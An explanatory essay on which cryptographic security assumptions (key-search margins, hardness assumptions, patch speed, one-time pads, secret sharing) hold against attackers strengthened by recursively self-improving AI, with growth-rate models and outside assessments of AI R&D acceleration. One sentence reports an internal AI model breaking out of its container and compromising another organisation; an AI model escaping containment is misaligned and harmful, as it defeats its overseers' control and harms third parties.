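# Which security assumptions hold under recursive self-improvement of AI systems, and which break

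## What security assumptions are and what self-improving AI changes

Computer security is the practice of keeping data and machines under their owners' control while other people try to take that control away. Nobody can guarantee this against every conceivable attacker, so each claim that a system is secure depends on security assumptions, which are statements about the attacker, the mathematics or the system that must be true for the claim to be true. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. An attacker who could use such systems would improve as they did. Some assumptions that engineers made with slower attackers in mind could become false immediately, while others might never become false.

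For example, a clinic might email a patient her test results in December 2026 and tell her that the message will stay secret for 20 years.

### What the clinic's promise depends on

The clinic's software encrypts the message by combining the readable text (the plaintext) with a secret key, a random string that is usually 128 or 256 bits long. The result is a ciphertext that looks like noise to anyone without the key. The usual method is AES, the US standard cipher, which uses the same key to turn the ciphertext back into plaintext.

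That leaves the problem of getting the key to the patient. Public-key cryptography solves it with a pair of keys. The patient's device publishes the public key and stores the secret key privately. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the software uses it only to send a short AES key and encrypts the message itself with AES. A digital signature is a short string that the holder of a secret key computes from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. The clinic needs signatures as well as encryption, to check that the public key it found belongs to the patient.

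For the promise to come true, at least the following must hold until the end of 2046:

- Computing power: no attacker can afford to try the possible keys one by one.
- Mathematical knowledge: no attacker has, or finds, a much quicker way than trying keys, either for AES or for the public-key method that delivered the AES key.
- Speed: when somebody discovers a flaw in the mail software, the repair reaches the clinic and the patient before an attacker does.
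- Skill: the people who can find such flaws are few, and they have richer targets.
- Access: the attacker sees the ciphertext go past but cannot read the memory of either machine, or stand beside one with a measuring instrument.
- Code: the software does what the cipher's specification describes, and nobody can predict its random keys.
- People: the staff, the patient and whoever wrote the software do not give the message away, by mistake or for money.

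Hardly anyone who makes a promise like the clinic's writes all this down. Computing power is the item cryptographers have learned to quantify. They measure it in bits of security, based on the best known attack. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a strength of S bits to mean that breaking the system takes roughly 2^S basic operations. AES with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security, because nobody knows an attack on the full cipher that does much better than trying every key.

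2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tested a billion billion keys a second for the whole 20 years would try about 2^89 keys, which is 39 bits short, or a factor of roughly 540 billion. Adding one bit to the key offsets each doubling of the attacker's speed.

In public-key systems, the length of the key differs from its bits of security. Anyone who can factor very large numbers can break RSA, for instance, and mathematicians know factoring methods that are far better than trial and error. As these methods improve, RSA keys have to be longer to give the same security. According to the NIST draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), an RSA key needs 3,072 bits to give 128 bits of security and 15,360 bits to give 256.

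### How theory describes the attacker

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers who follow it assume that the attacker knows the design and make security depend on the key alone, partly because a user can replace a leaked key in moments, while a leaked design may be in millions of devices. An AI system that has read every standard and every published line of code has therefore learned nothing that a well-made cipher needed to hide, but it is a greater threat to companies that rely on hidden designs.

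The designer's other assumptions about the attacker go into an adversary model, a written description of what the attacker can see, do and compute. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell give the general form of a security definition as "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The break is hard to specify. Their students usually first propose that the attacker must not find the key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the plaintext meets that definition. The next proposal, that the attacker must not recover the whole plaintext, would allow a scheme that reveals 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. Katz and Lindell settle on a definition under which the attacker cannot compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext, even whether the salary is above $100,000.

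Specifying the attacker's power means stating its access (only listening, say, or also getting messages of its choice encrypted) and its computing resources, but not its strategy. Katz and Lindell call this the arbitrary adversary principle. Goldreich's *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (2019) defends it on the ground that the attacker moves after the designer has finished and will look for whatever the designer did not envision. There, the attacker is any algorithm whose running time is at most some polynomial in the key length n, whether n^2 or n^1000. If every attack takes roughly 2^n steps, a long enough key defeats all of these algorithms.

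The security definition covers every algorithm within the resource bound, including those nobody has thought of yet. An AI attacker is one of these algorithms, however clever it is, and so is any attack that an AI system discovers in the future. (Cryptographers use a separate model for quantum computers.) If a fast way to break a cipher exists, the cipher was insecure by this definition from the day it came out, even if nobody discovers the attack until later.

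In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a poster named Doge Protocol (2023) asked NIST's post-quantum mailing list whether AI could learn to break ciphers, before it was any good at doing so. Mike Ounsworth of the security company Entrust expected AI to speed up the search for better factoring and lattice algorithms (a lattice is a many-dimensional grid of points, on which many newer ciphers depend), but he saw no reason it would invalidate existing security proofs. He was right about the proofs. Most show that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve a particular mathematical problem, which stays true whoever the attacker is. But they don't show that the problem is hard, and a better lattice algorithm would make lattice problems easier to solve. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare said in the same thread that designers hope breaking a cipher takes some minimum effort, and that they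 have misjudged the effort before.

### Where a fixed attacker gets in

If the definitions already allow for any algorithm, the idea of an attacker with fixed abilities must come from elsewhere. It comes partly from the evidence for hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient method solves a given problem. Nearly all of modern cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Goldreich acknowledges that nobody can prove they exist. He justifies assuming that they do by citing the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Katz and Lindell likewise base their confidence in an assumption on how long people have examined it without refuting it.

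That is evidence about human effort at human speed, and the effort has been uneven. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI codebreaking, points out that the best analysts spent decades on a few flagship standards such as AES and left scores of lesser ciphers under-analysed. The paper predicts that AI will end this "security by scarcity of human attention". If so, a cipher's age is a poor guide to its strength, and the amount of competent attack it has survived would be a better one.

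Parameters also account for some of this fixity. The clinic can't use a theorem about "long enough" keys until somebody picks a length, which requires estimating the best attack and the biggest attacker budget over the life of the data. NIST acknowledges this by defining its lowest category of security against an attacker "presumed to lack the resources" to search the keys of a 128-bit cipher. Barker and Barker also report that advances in codebreaking and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number of bits for different types of algorithm.

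Barker and Barker attach a date to this estimate. They define an algorithm security lifetime as the period for which data protected by a given algorithm and key size should stay safe, and they tell users to count backwards from its end. If the lifetime ends on December 31, 2050, nobody should use the algorithm after December 31, 2040 for data that must stay secret for 10 years. By that rule, the clinic needs an algorithm whose lifetime runs to the end of 2046. Barker and Barker list newly discovered weaknesses and unanticipated increases in attackers' processing capability among the things that can shorten a lifetime, and self-improving AI might lead to both.

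Changing ciphers in 2035 won't protect the clinic's message either. Barker and Barker advise users to assume that anyone who saw the ciphertext may have kept a copy to decrypt later. A signed document, however, stays trustworthy if its owner adds a stronger signature before the old algorithm fails.

Security also depends on operating practice. Estimates of strength assume that people generate and handle keys by the rules, and Barker and Barker note that they often do not. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proven secure but failed once engineers put them on smart cards, where attackers could work out the key from fluctuations in the card's power consumption. The proofs were still correct, but their adversary model did not include an attacker who could measure power. Some of the clinic's assumptions, such as the repair arriving in time or the experts being busy elsewhere,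 were never defined and are only habits that have worked so far.

### What self-improving AI would change

The term "recursive self-improvement" has a weak form, in which AI speeds up research that people still lead, and a strong form, in which AI chooses the research, does it, judges the result and builds the next system. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the strong form, an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote that it had not reached that point, though it was already delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar line, where the innovation loop no longer requires humans.

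There are also intermediate forms. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits the outcome of automatic checks, or nobody. Nearly all the papers belong to the middle group. Public evidence is therefore mostly about the weak form, and statements about the strong form are inferences from it. Chen and colleagues caution that the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see only what those companies publish.

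Researchers disagree about whether the strong form will arrive and whether its gains would compound. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. They accepted that AI can improve AI development, but 16 voiced doubts at some point about the "recursive" part. Someone checking security assumptions can make a fair amount of progress without resolving this disagreement, because an assumption with days to spare can fail under the weak form alone. The strong form matters most for assumptions with much larger margins.

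Either form could change attackers in three ways. First, it could give them more computation for the same money. Willison (2026) quotes an expectation that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, will discover "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. Such gains would help only slowly against the clinic's AES key, because each doubling of computation offsets one bit of the key. Some may not help at all. A trick that reduces the computation needed to train neural networks might not speed up trying AES keys, which is already a short loop of simple steps.

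New methods of attack reduce security more abruptly, since a single idea can remove many bits at once. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* calls codebreaking uniquely suited to AI because a program can immediately check whether a candidate key decrypts the message. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the checking is strongest. These two observations suggest that codebreaking would be among the earlier skills to benefit, but no one has measured this under full self-improvement.

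The remaining change is faster action. One of Field's interviewees said of self-improvement, "It just speeds up other threat models." Field found worries in 17 of the 25 transcripts about what he calls adaptation lag, the widening gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions respond. For the clinic, that gap is the time between someone finding a flaw in the mail program and the fix reaching its computers. Defenders can use the same AI, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that they do, but it says it is hard to predict whether recursive improvement would favour AI capabilities or the research meant to keep them safe and secure.

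### The audit and its three verdicts

An audit of security assumptions can take these changes in order:

1. List the assumptions behind the claim, including the ones nobody wrote down.
2. Sort them by what keeps them true. It may be counting or physics, an unsolved mathematical problem, the pace of repairs, the correctness of code, or barriers and people.
3. Set a growth rate for the attacker, and record how much of it comes from observation and how much from a guess about the strong form.
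4. Test each kind of assumption against that attacker.
5. Decide what to replace, and by when.

Step 4 ends in one of three verdicts. An assumption holds outright if it is true for any attacker, whatever the growth rate. Few assumptions hold outright, and the best-known example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The ciphertext does not determine the message, so more computing power cannot help an attacker recover it.

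An assumption holds within a margin if it is true until the attacker improves by a stated amount, which must be given with a unit. For example, "No attacker can try all the AES keys by 2046" holds within a margin of 39 bits against an attacker who tests a billion billion keys a second. If that attacker becomes a million times faster, about 19 bits remain. The growth rate from step 3 can be used to convert such a margin into a date. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that, because of such margins, weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standard. Reviewers found that a lattice attack Anthropic published in late November 2026 needed more computation than attacks already known.

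An assumption fails if it is false for the attacker under consideration, whether or not AI is involved. If the clinic had assumed that nobody would keep a copy of the ciphertext, that assumption would fail today against anyone who can tap the line and store the traffic.

The clinic needs all of its assumptions to hold, so its promise is only as good as the assumption with the worst verdict. Step 5 therefore begins with that assumption. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key takes little effort and adds 128 bits to an already wide margin, but it doesn't protect a patient whose mail program goes a month between repairs.

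## Setting how fast the attacker is assumed to improve

To turn a margin such as the clinic's 39 bits into a date, an auditor needs to know how fast the attacker improves, and with self-improving AI that rate may change. People who study self-improvement have mostly borrowed an equation from economics for research that builds on its own results.

### The feedback equation

Call the capability of AI software A. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count it in workers. A doubles when an improvement lets the same computers run twice as many copies of the AI, or when it helps research as much as twice as many copies would. Call the research effort R. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the equation is

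dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

The left side of the equation is the speed at which capability rises. The exponent a describes crowding. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles progress, in which case a is below 1. The exponent b describes how ideas get harder to find. The larger b is, the more effort the next improvement takes compared with the last one.

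As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, R is proportional to A, and substituting A for R gives dA/dt = A^(1−b+a). Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(a−b). If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The growth rate falls if a is smaller than b, so doublings take longer and longer.

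So the question is whether a/b, usually written r, is above or below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". People can try to measure r because it is the number of times software doubles while the total research effort so far doubles once.

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, so the doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 months and so on. (Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the previous one, so this happens when a exceeds b by about 0.32.) By month 24, the software has doubled 7 times and is 128 times as capable. By month 29, it has doubled 15 times and is 32,768 times as capable. An attacker who kept doubling every 6 months would have finished only 4 doublings by month 29.

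However many doublings occur, their total time never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. Taken literally, the model implies infinite capability at month 30. Some limit must slow progress before then, because the 30th doubling would take about seven hours, which is hardly enough time to run an experiment and learn whether the last idea worked.

Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has fully automated AI research. They lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the example, with a = 0.6 and a ceiling 20 doublings away (about a millionfold), their rule delays the seventh doubling by less than a month. But by month 30 the attacker has had ten doublings instead of infinitely many, and each doubling from the 13th onwards takes longer than the one before.

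In the example, the accelerating attacker and the one who doubles every 6 months have both doubled twice after 12 months. With the usual noise in the data, somebody who plotted the two histories would struggle to tell them apart.

### What the ratio might be

The cleanest data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI compared those gains with the number of tests needed to get them and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a value above it. Epoch AI cites estimates of about 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so the returns to software research seem unusually high.

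Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the published estimates, including two by Ho and Whitfill, and added his own:

| What the estimate measures | Source | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of skill | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for full automation | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
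| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. The numbers are also less certain than they look. Davidson and Houlden start from an observed 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because better training makes models smarter as well as more efficient, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they cut it to 3 because the computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new, larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen with time. Every step is defensible, but without the first doubling the same chain ends at about 0.6, which means progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much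 faith in the specific numbers.

Acceleration can be gentle even when the ratio *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions put *a* at 0.3. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, and an *r* of 3.6 shortens each doubling by only 14%. The 20% in the worked example is therefore a harsh assumption.

Its starting speed, however, is modest. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months, and that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days. The rapid progress in their forecast comes mostly from this initial speedup, which they estimate largely from researchers' guesses. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

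### Compute, experiments and data

The equation treats research as thinking, but AI research also needs experiments that use many chips. If a million AI researchers have to wait for the same computers, their number may not matter much. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research computing. In their main model, the two replace each other easily, so self-improvement could speed up without more chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that labour could hardly replace computing at all. They had little data on research computing and wages, and they wanted randomised trials to settle the question.

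*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises a similar objection in reply to Forethought, the research group behind Davidson and Houlden's paper. It uses a common economic formula that gives computing about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. With computing fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the total effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. That cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden had included a similar bottleneck, but with labour at one-half. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the weight given to labour, which nobody has measured well. The reply proposes measuring it, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

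Tadepalli leaves out experiments and finds a different obstacle. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing, or its efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks. Growth takes off only if both improve fast enough. He drew his inputs at random from the published ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs together.

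Data could also run short. A model that trains on its own output needs an external check to tell good output from bad. Chen and colleagues report that self-training degrades without one. One failure they describe is model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated data get worse with each generation.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test that always finishes can correctly decide, for every proposed new version of an AI system, whether it is really better. For any such test, they construct a program that runs the test on itself, then does badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it. A test can be right about a bounded score, such as performance on a fixed set of tasks within a time limit, but they also construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while true performance falls.

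This theorem concerns guarantees over all possible programs. A laboratory can make a lot of progress without such guarantees, so the theorem doesn't limit how fast an attacker can improve. The problem also affects codebreaking less than most work, because a proposed solution can be checked instantly. But the theorem is still a good reason to be careful with growth rates based on benchmark scores, as most of the available ones are.

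### What outsiders have seen inside the companies

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

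The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods of analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. These figures are multiples of the rate of improvement, so if an attacker's capability had been doubling every 6 months, a figure of 2 would mean that it doubled every 3 months instead.

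METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae adds that Anthropic's researchers used their models mostly as assistants, so this is evidence of the weak form of self-improvement. METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months, which bears on the dispute above. However, it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

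METR gave reasons to doubt its main number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The number could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may well be right, but the redactions leave an auditor relying on METR's judgement, and researchers at both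 METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read much of the redacted evidence.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models undermine that argument.

An auditor who took the growth rate from Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 would also have set it too low. METR said that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold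 for automated research.

Some other estimates are much higher but rest on much weaker evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

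A large individual speed-up can also shrink by the time it reaches the whole company, because coding is only part of the work. A commenter on a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa of METR considered the extreme case of infinitely fast coding. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code needs its share of that work, output can at most double.

Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. It sorted its model research into 378 task types, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli wanted to use the ratings but found that the company had published only aggregate shares, without the tasks or individual scores. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a goal and doesn't give an auditor a rate.

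Two trends that don't depend on internal documents are more useful. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the best models complete 50% of the time. According to Tadepalli, this task length doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days counting from 2023.

The other trend is a fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Tadepalli cites an estimate that, for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, this has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. The estimate is based on the prices of a few open models over a short period. When he combines it with estimates from training, the rate drops to about 2.5-fold a year, which means the computing needed halves every nine months.

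There is very little evidence about the strong form. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked a commercial AI system to train a language model from scratch, as any customer could. The system completed every step from a single prompt and then tried out improvements, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still far less capable than the system that built it. Conitzer thinks the full process might stall or accelerate, and that there is less direct evidence for it than for AI's ability to break into computers.

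### From AI research to attacks

These rates measure how quickly AI improves at AI research and benchmark tasks, not how quickly an attacker improves. How much of that improvement carries over to attacks depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

Extra AI workers add almost nothing to a brute-force search for an AES key. They should help much more with searching the clinic's mail program for flaws, at least until they have found the easy ones, because twice as many workers can read twice as much code. Ten thousand AI mathematicians could spend a year looking for a better attack on a lattice problem and find nothing, either because they missed the idea or because there isn't one. More workers raise the chance of a discovery each month, but they don't determine how many bits of security it would remove.

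Field gives three reasons to expect AI to improve at AI research faster than at other work: programs can check code automatically, AI companies are targeting this skill, and gains in it help build the next system. Only the first clearly applies to hacking and codebreaking, so attack skill should lag behind research skill on this argument. But Conitzer's comparison of the evidence suggests the opposite for now, because it is already well established that AI can hack, but not that it can build a better successor on its own. It makes sense to measure each type of attack separately and to use the rates in this section as a starting guess where no measurement exists.

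How fast an attacker improves also depends on which models they can access. Of the 20 researchers who told Field clearly what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release. If companies keep these models internal, criminals who rent or download their AI would be some distance behind the frontier, and their capabilities would grow with those of the released models. That gap can close in a day if a company publishes a model or somebody steals one. A model may also escape on its own. Field mentions the internal OpenAI model that broke out of its container in July 2026 and compromised another organisation.

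### Three attackers

No single rate fits all this, so the audit uses three. Each starts from the abilities of today's best attackers, and the table gives the number of completed doublings in the skill the attack needs.

| Attacker | Rule | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | One doubling every 6 months | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Accelerating | First doubling in 6 months, each later one 20% shorter, ceiling at 20 | 2 | 7 | 20 |
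| Sudden jump | As steady, plus one leap of unknown size on an unknown date | 2, plus any jump | 4, plus any jump | 5, plus any jump |

The steady attacker is the profile closest to observed trends. Its 6-month period falls between the 131 days and nine months of the public trends, but those trends measure AI tasks, so applying them to attacks is already an inference. An auditor who thinks METR's doubled rate applies to attackers can shorten the period to 3 months. The profile requires only that the weak form of self-improvement continue.

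The accelerating attacker follows the worked example but stops improving after 20 doublings, a gain of about a millionfold. Its later months are a guess about the strong form. This version is harder on the defender than Davidson and Houlden's gradual slowing, which would leave the attacker at ten doublings in month 30, so an assumption that survives this version would also survive theirs. Where a doubling carries over to testing keys, the defender loses one bit of security.

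The sudden jump represents a new mathematical idea, or a much stronger model that reaches attackers overnight, and can't be derived from a growth curve. The weak form of self-improvement is enough to produce either. Nobody can say how large the jump will be, so the auditor works out the largest jump the assumption would survive, and then how long the owner would need to replace whatever failed. The clinic could switch to a new cipher within a few months, but that would protect only messages sent after the switch.

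## Checking which guarantees rest on counting and physics

The one-time pad's secrecy is unconditional because the ciphertext does not determine the message. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. The pad is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A message that trying every key cannot reveal

Suppose the clinic wants to send the patient the word CLEAR, and the two share a key of five random letters, QXBMD. The clinic numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the matching message letter, starting again at A after Z, and sends SIFMU. The patient subtracts the key and reads CLEAR. Computers do the same with bits.

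Trying every key wouldn't help an attacker, even though there are only 26^5 of them, just under 12 million, and a phone could try them all in a second. The key YXDID turns SIFMU into ULCER, and for every other five-letter string there is also exactly one key that turns SIFMU into it. An attacker who tries every key ends up with a list of all five-letter strings, which they could have written down without intercepting anything.

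Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. A random key turns any five-letter message m into SIFMU with probability 1/26^5. Because that probability is the same for every m, P(m | SIFMU) = P(m). An attacker who was 90% sure the message was CLEAR before seeing SIFMU is still 90% sure afterward. The ciphertext does show that the word has five letters, so a careful clinic would pad all its messages to the same length.

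The drawback is the size of the key. Shannon also proved that any unbreakable cipher is essentially a one-time pad, as *Unconditionally secure authentication* recounts. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, some messages cannot have produced the ciphertext, and the attacker can rule them out. This is true of AES. Decrypting a page of email with all 2^128 keys gives at most 2^128 candidate texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the readable one is almost certainly the message, so the patient is protected only by the amount of work needed to find it.

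The pad also fails if anyone uses it twice. If the clinic sends ULCER with the key QXBMD, the ciphertext is KIDQU. SIFMU and KIDQU have the same second and fifth letters, so an eavesdropper can tell that the original words also match in those positions.

The key must also be truly random. If software stretches a short seed into a long pad, the attacker can try the seeds, and flawed random numbers make the right one easier to find. The pad also has to reach the patient safely. The clinic could hand her a memory card at an appointment, and one gigabyte would cover 10,000 messages of 100 kilobytes each. If the clinic instead sent the pad encrypted with AES, the messages would be no safer than AES.

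So no attacker, however capable, can learn anything from the ciphertext alone except its length. But keeping the card from being copied depends on people and devices, and a better attacker could find a way to copy it.

### Splitting a secret and detecting forgeries

A single card is easy to lose, and each spare copy is another one that could be stolen. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a secret into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

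Shamir used polynomials instead. For k = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, the randomly chosen slope is 7, and we keep only remainders after division by 11. The line 5 + 7x then has the values 1, 8 and 4 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and three people get one value each. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the secret, which is its value at x = 0. Someone who holds only the first value learns nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives the value 1 at x = 1. Larger values of k need polynomials of higher degree, and real systems use a much larger prime than 11.

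This guarantee holds outright if the slope is random and the attacker has fewer than k pieces. The limit on how many pieces an attacker can collect is a different sort of assumption, because one flaw might expose every piece if all three holders run the same mail program. Shamir proposed issuing new pieces from time to time, using a new random curve through the same secret, so that stolen old pieces do not combine with new ones. The attacker then has to steal k pieces between two refreshes, so the owners must refresh more often if the attacker gets faster.

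Secrecy doesn't stop tampering either. An attacker who knows that SIFMU stands for CLEAR can replace it with KIDQU, and the patient will read ULCER. To prevent this, the clinic can attach a tag, a short number that depends on the message and on a secret key. Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter's *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981) describes tags that an enemy, "even one with infinite computer resources", cannot forge undetected.

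In a simple version, the message is a number m, the key is a pair of random numbers q and r below a prime p, and the tag is the remainder of q × m + r after division by p. Suppose the attacker intercepts one message and its tag. For every possible q, exactly one r produces that tag, so p keys remain possible. For any other message, those p keys give p different tags, so the attacker can only guess, with a 1 in p chance of being right. If p is about 2^64, that is 1 in 18 billion billion. Testing a guess also means sending it to the patient's device, which can stop accepting messages after a few failures.

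That version needs a key about twice as long as the message. Wegman and Carter shortened the key by compressing the message in rounds. Each round halves the message's length, using the same small key on every part of the message. The total key length grows only with the logarithm of the message length, and the forger's chance of success at most doubles.

Reusing the key breaks this scheme too, because two tags made with the same q and r differ by q × (m1 − m2), which is enough to solve for q and then r. As *Unconditionally secure authentication* explains, Wegman and Carter avoided replacing the whole key each time by encrypting every tag with a fresh one-time pad. Each further message then uses only as many new key bits as the tag has.

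### What trying every key costs

Few people want to carry cards of random numbers, so the clinic uses AES, and the attacker can in principle try keys until one works. We assume for now that AES is an ideal cipher, meaning that no attack on it is better than trying keys. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

Each doubling takes one bit off a key's effective strength. The accelerating attacker makes 15 doublings by month 29, which leaves a 128-bit key as strong as a 113-bit key is today. After all 20 doublings, it is as strong as a 108-bit key is today. An attacker who now tests a billion billion keys a second would then still need about 10 million years to try every possible 128-bit key.

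Granting the attacker those doublings is generous, because the speed of a key search depends on chips and electricity, not on better AI software. AI systems may design better chips, but somebody still has to manufacture and power them.

Bitcoin miners own the largest existing machinery for this kind of repetitive work. *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* estimates that searching all 128-bit keys would take about 9 billion years with the entire Bitcoin mining resources of 2026. The miners would be about 1,200 times as fast as the attacker who tests a billion billion keys a second, which would cut the clinic's 20-year margin from 39 bits to 29.

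A margin of 29 bits isn't comfortable if trial speed can follow the steady attacker's curve. Hardware on the Bitcoin scale that doubled its speed every six months would finish the search in about 17 years. That would be 2043, three years before the clinic's promise expires. Cooley's *Liaison statement*, a letter from a security director of the Internet standards body IETF, says classical supercomputers might manage it around 2090. The answer depends on how long key-testing hardware can keep doubling its speed, which physics limits.

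### The energy needed to count

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it adds entropy, which means heat.

The background temperature of space is about 2.7 K, and cooling a computer below that would use at least as much energy as it saved. At 2.7 K, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. A counter that stepped through 2^128 values and erased one bit at each step would need 8.8 × 10^15 joules, or 2.4 terawatt-hours. A large power station produces that in about 100 days, so this limit alone does not protect a 128-bit key.

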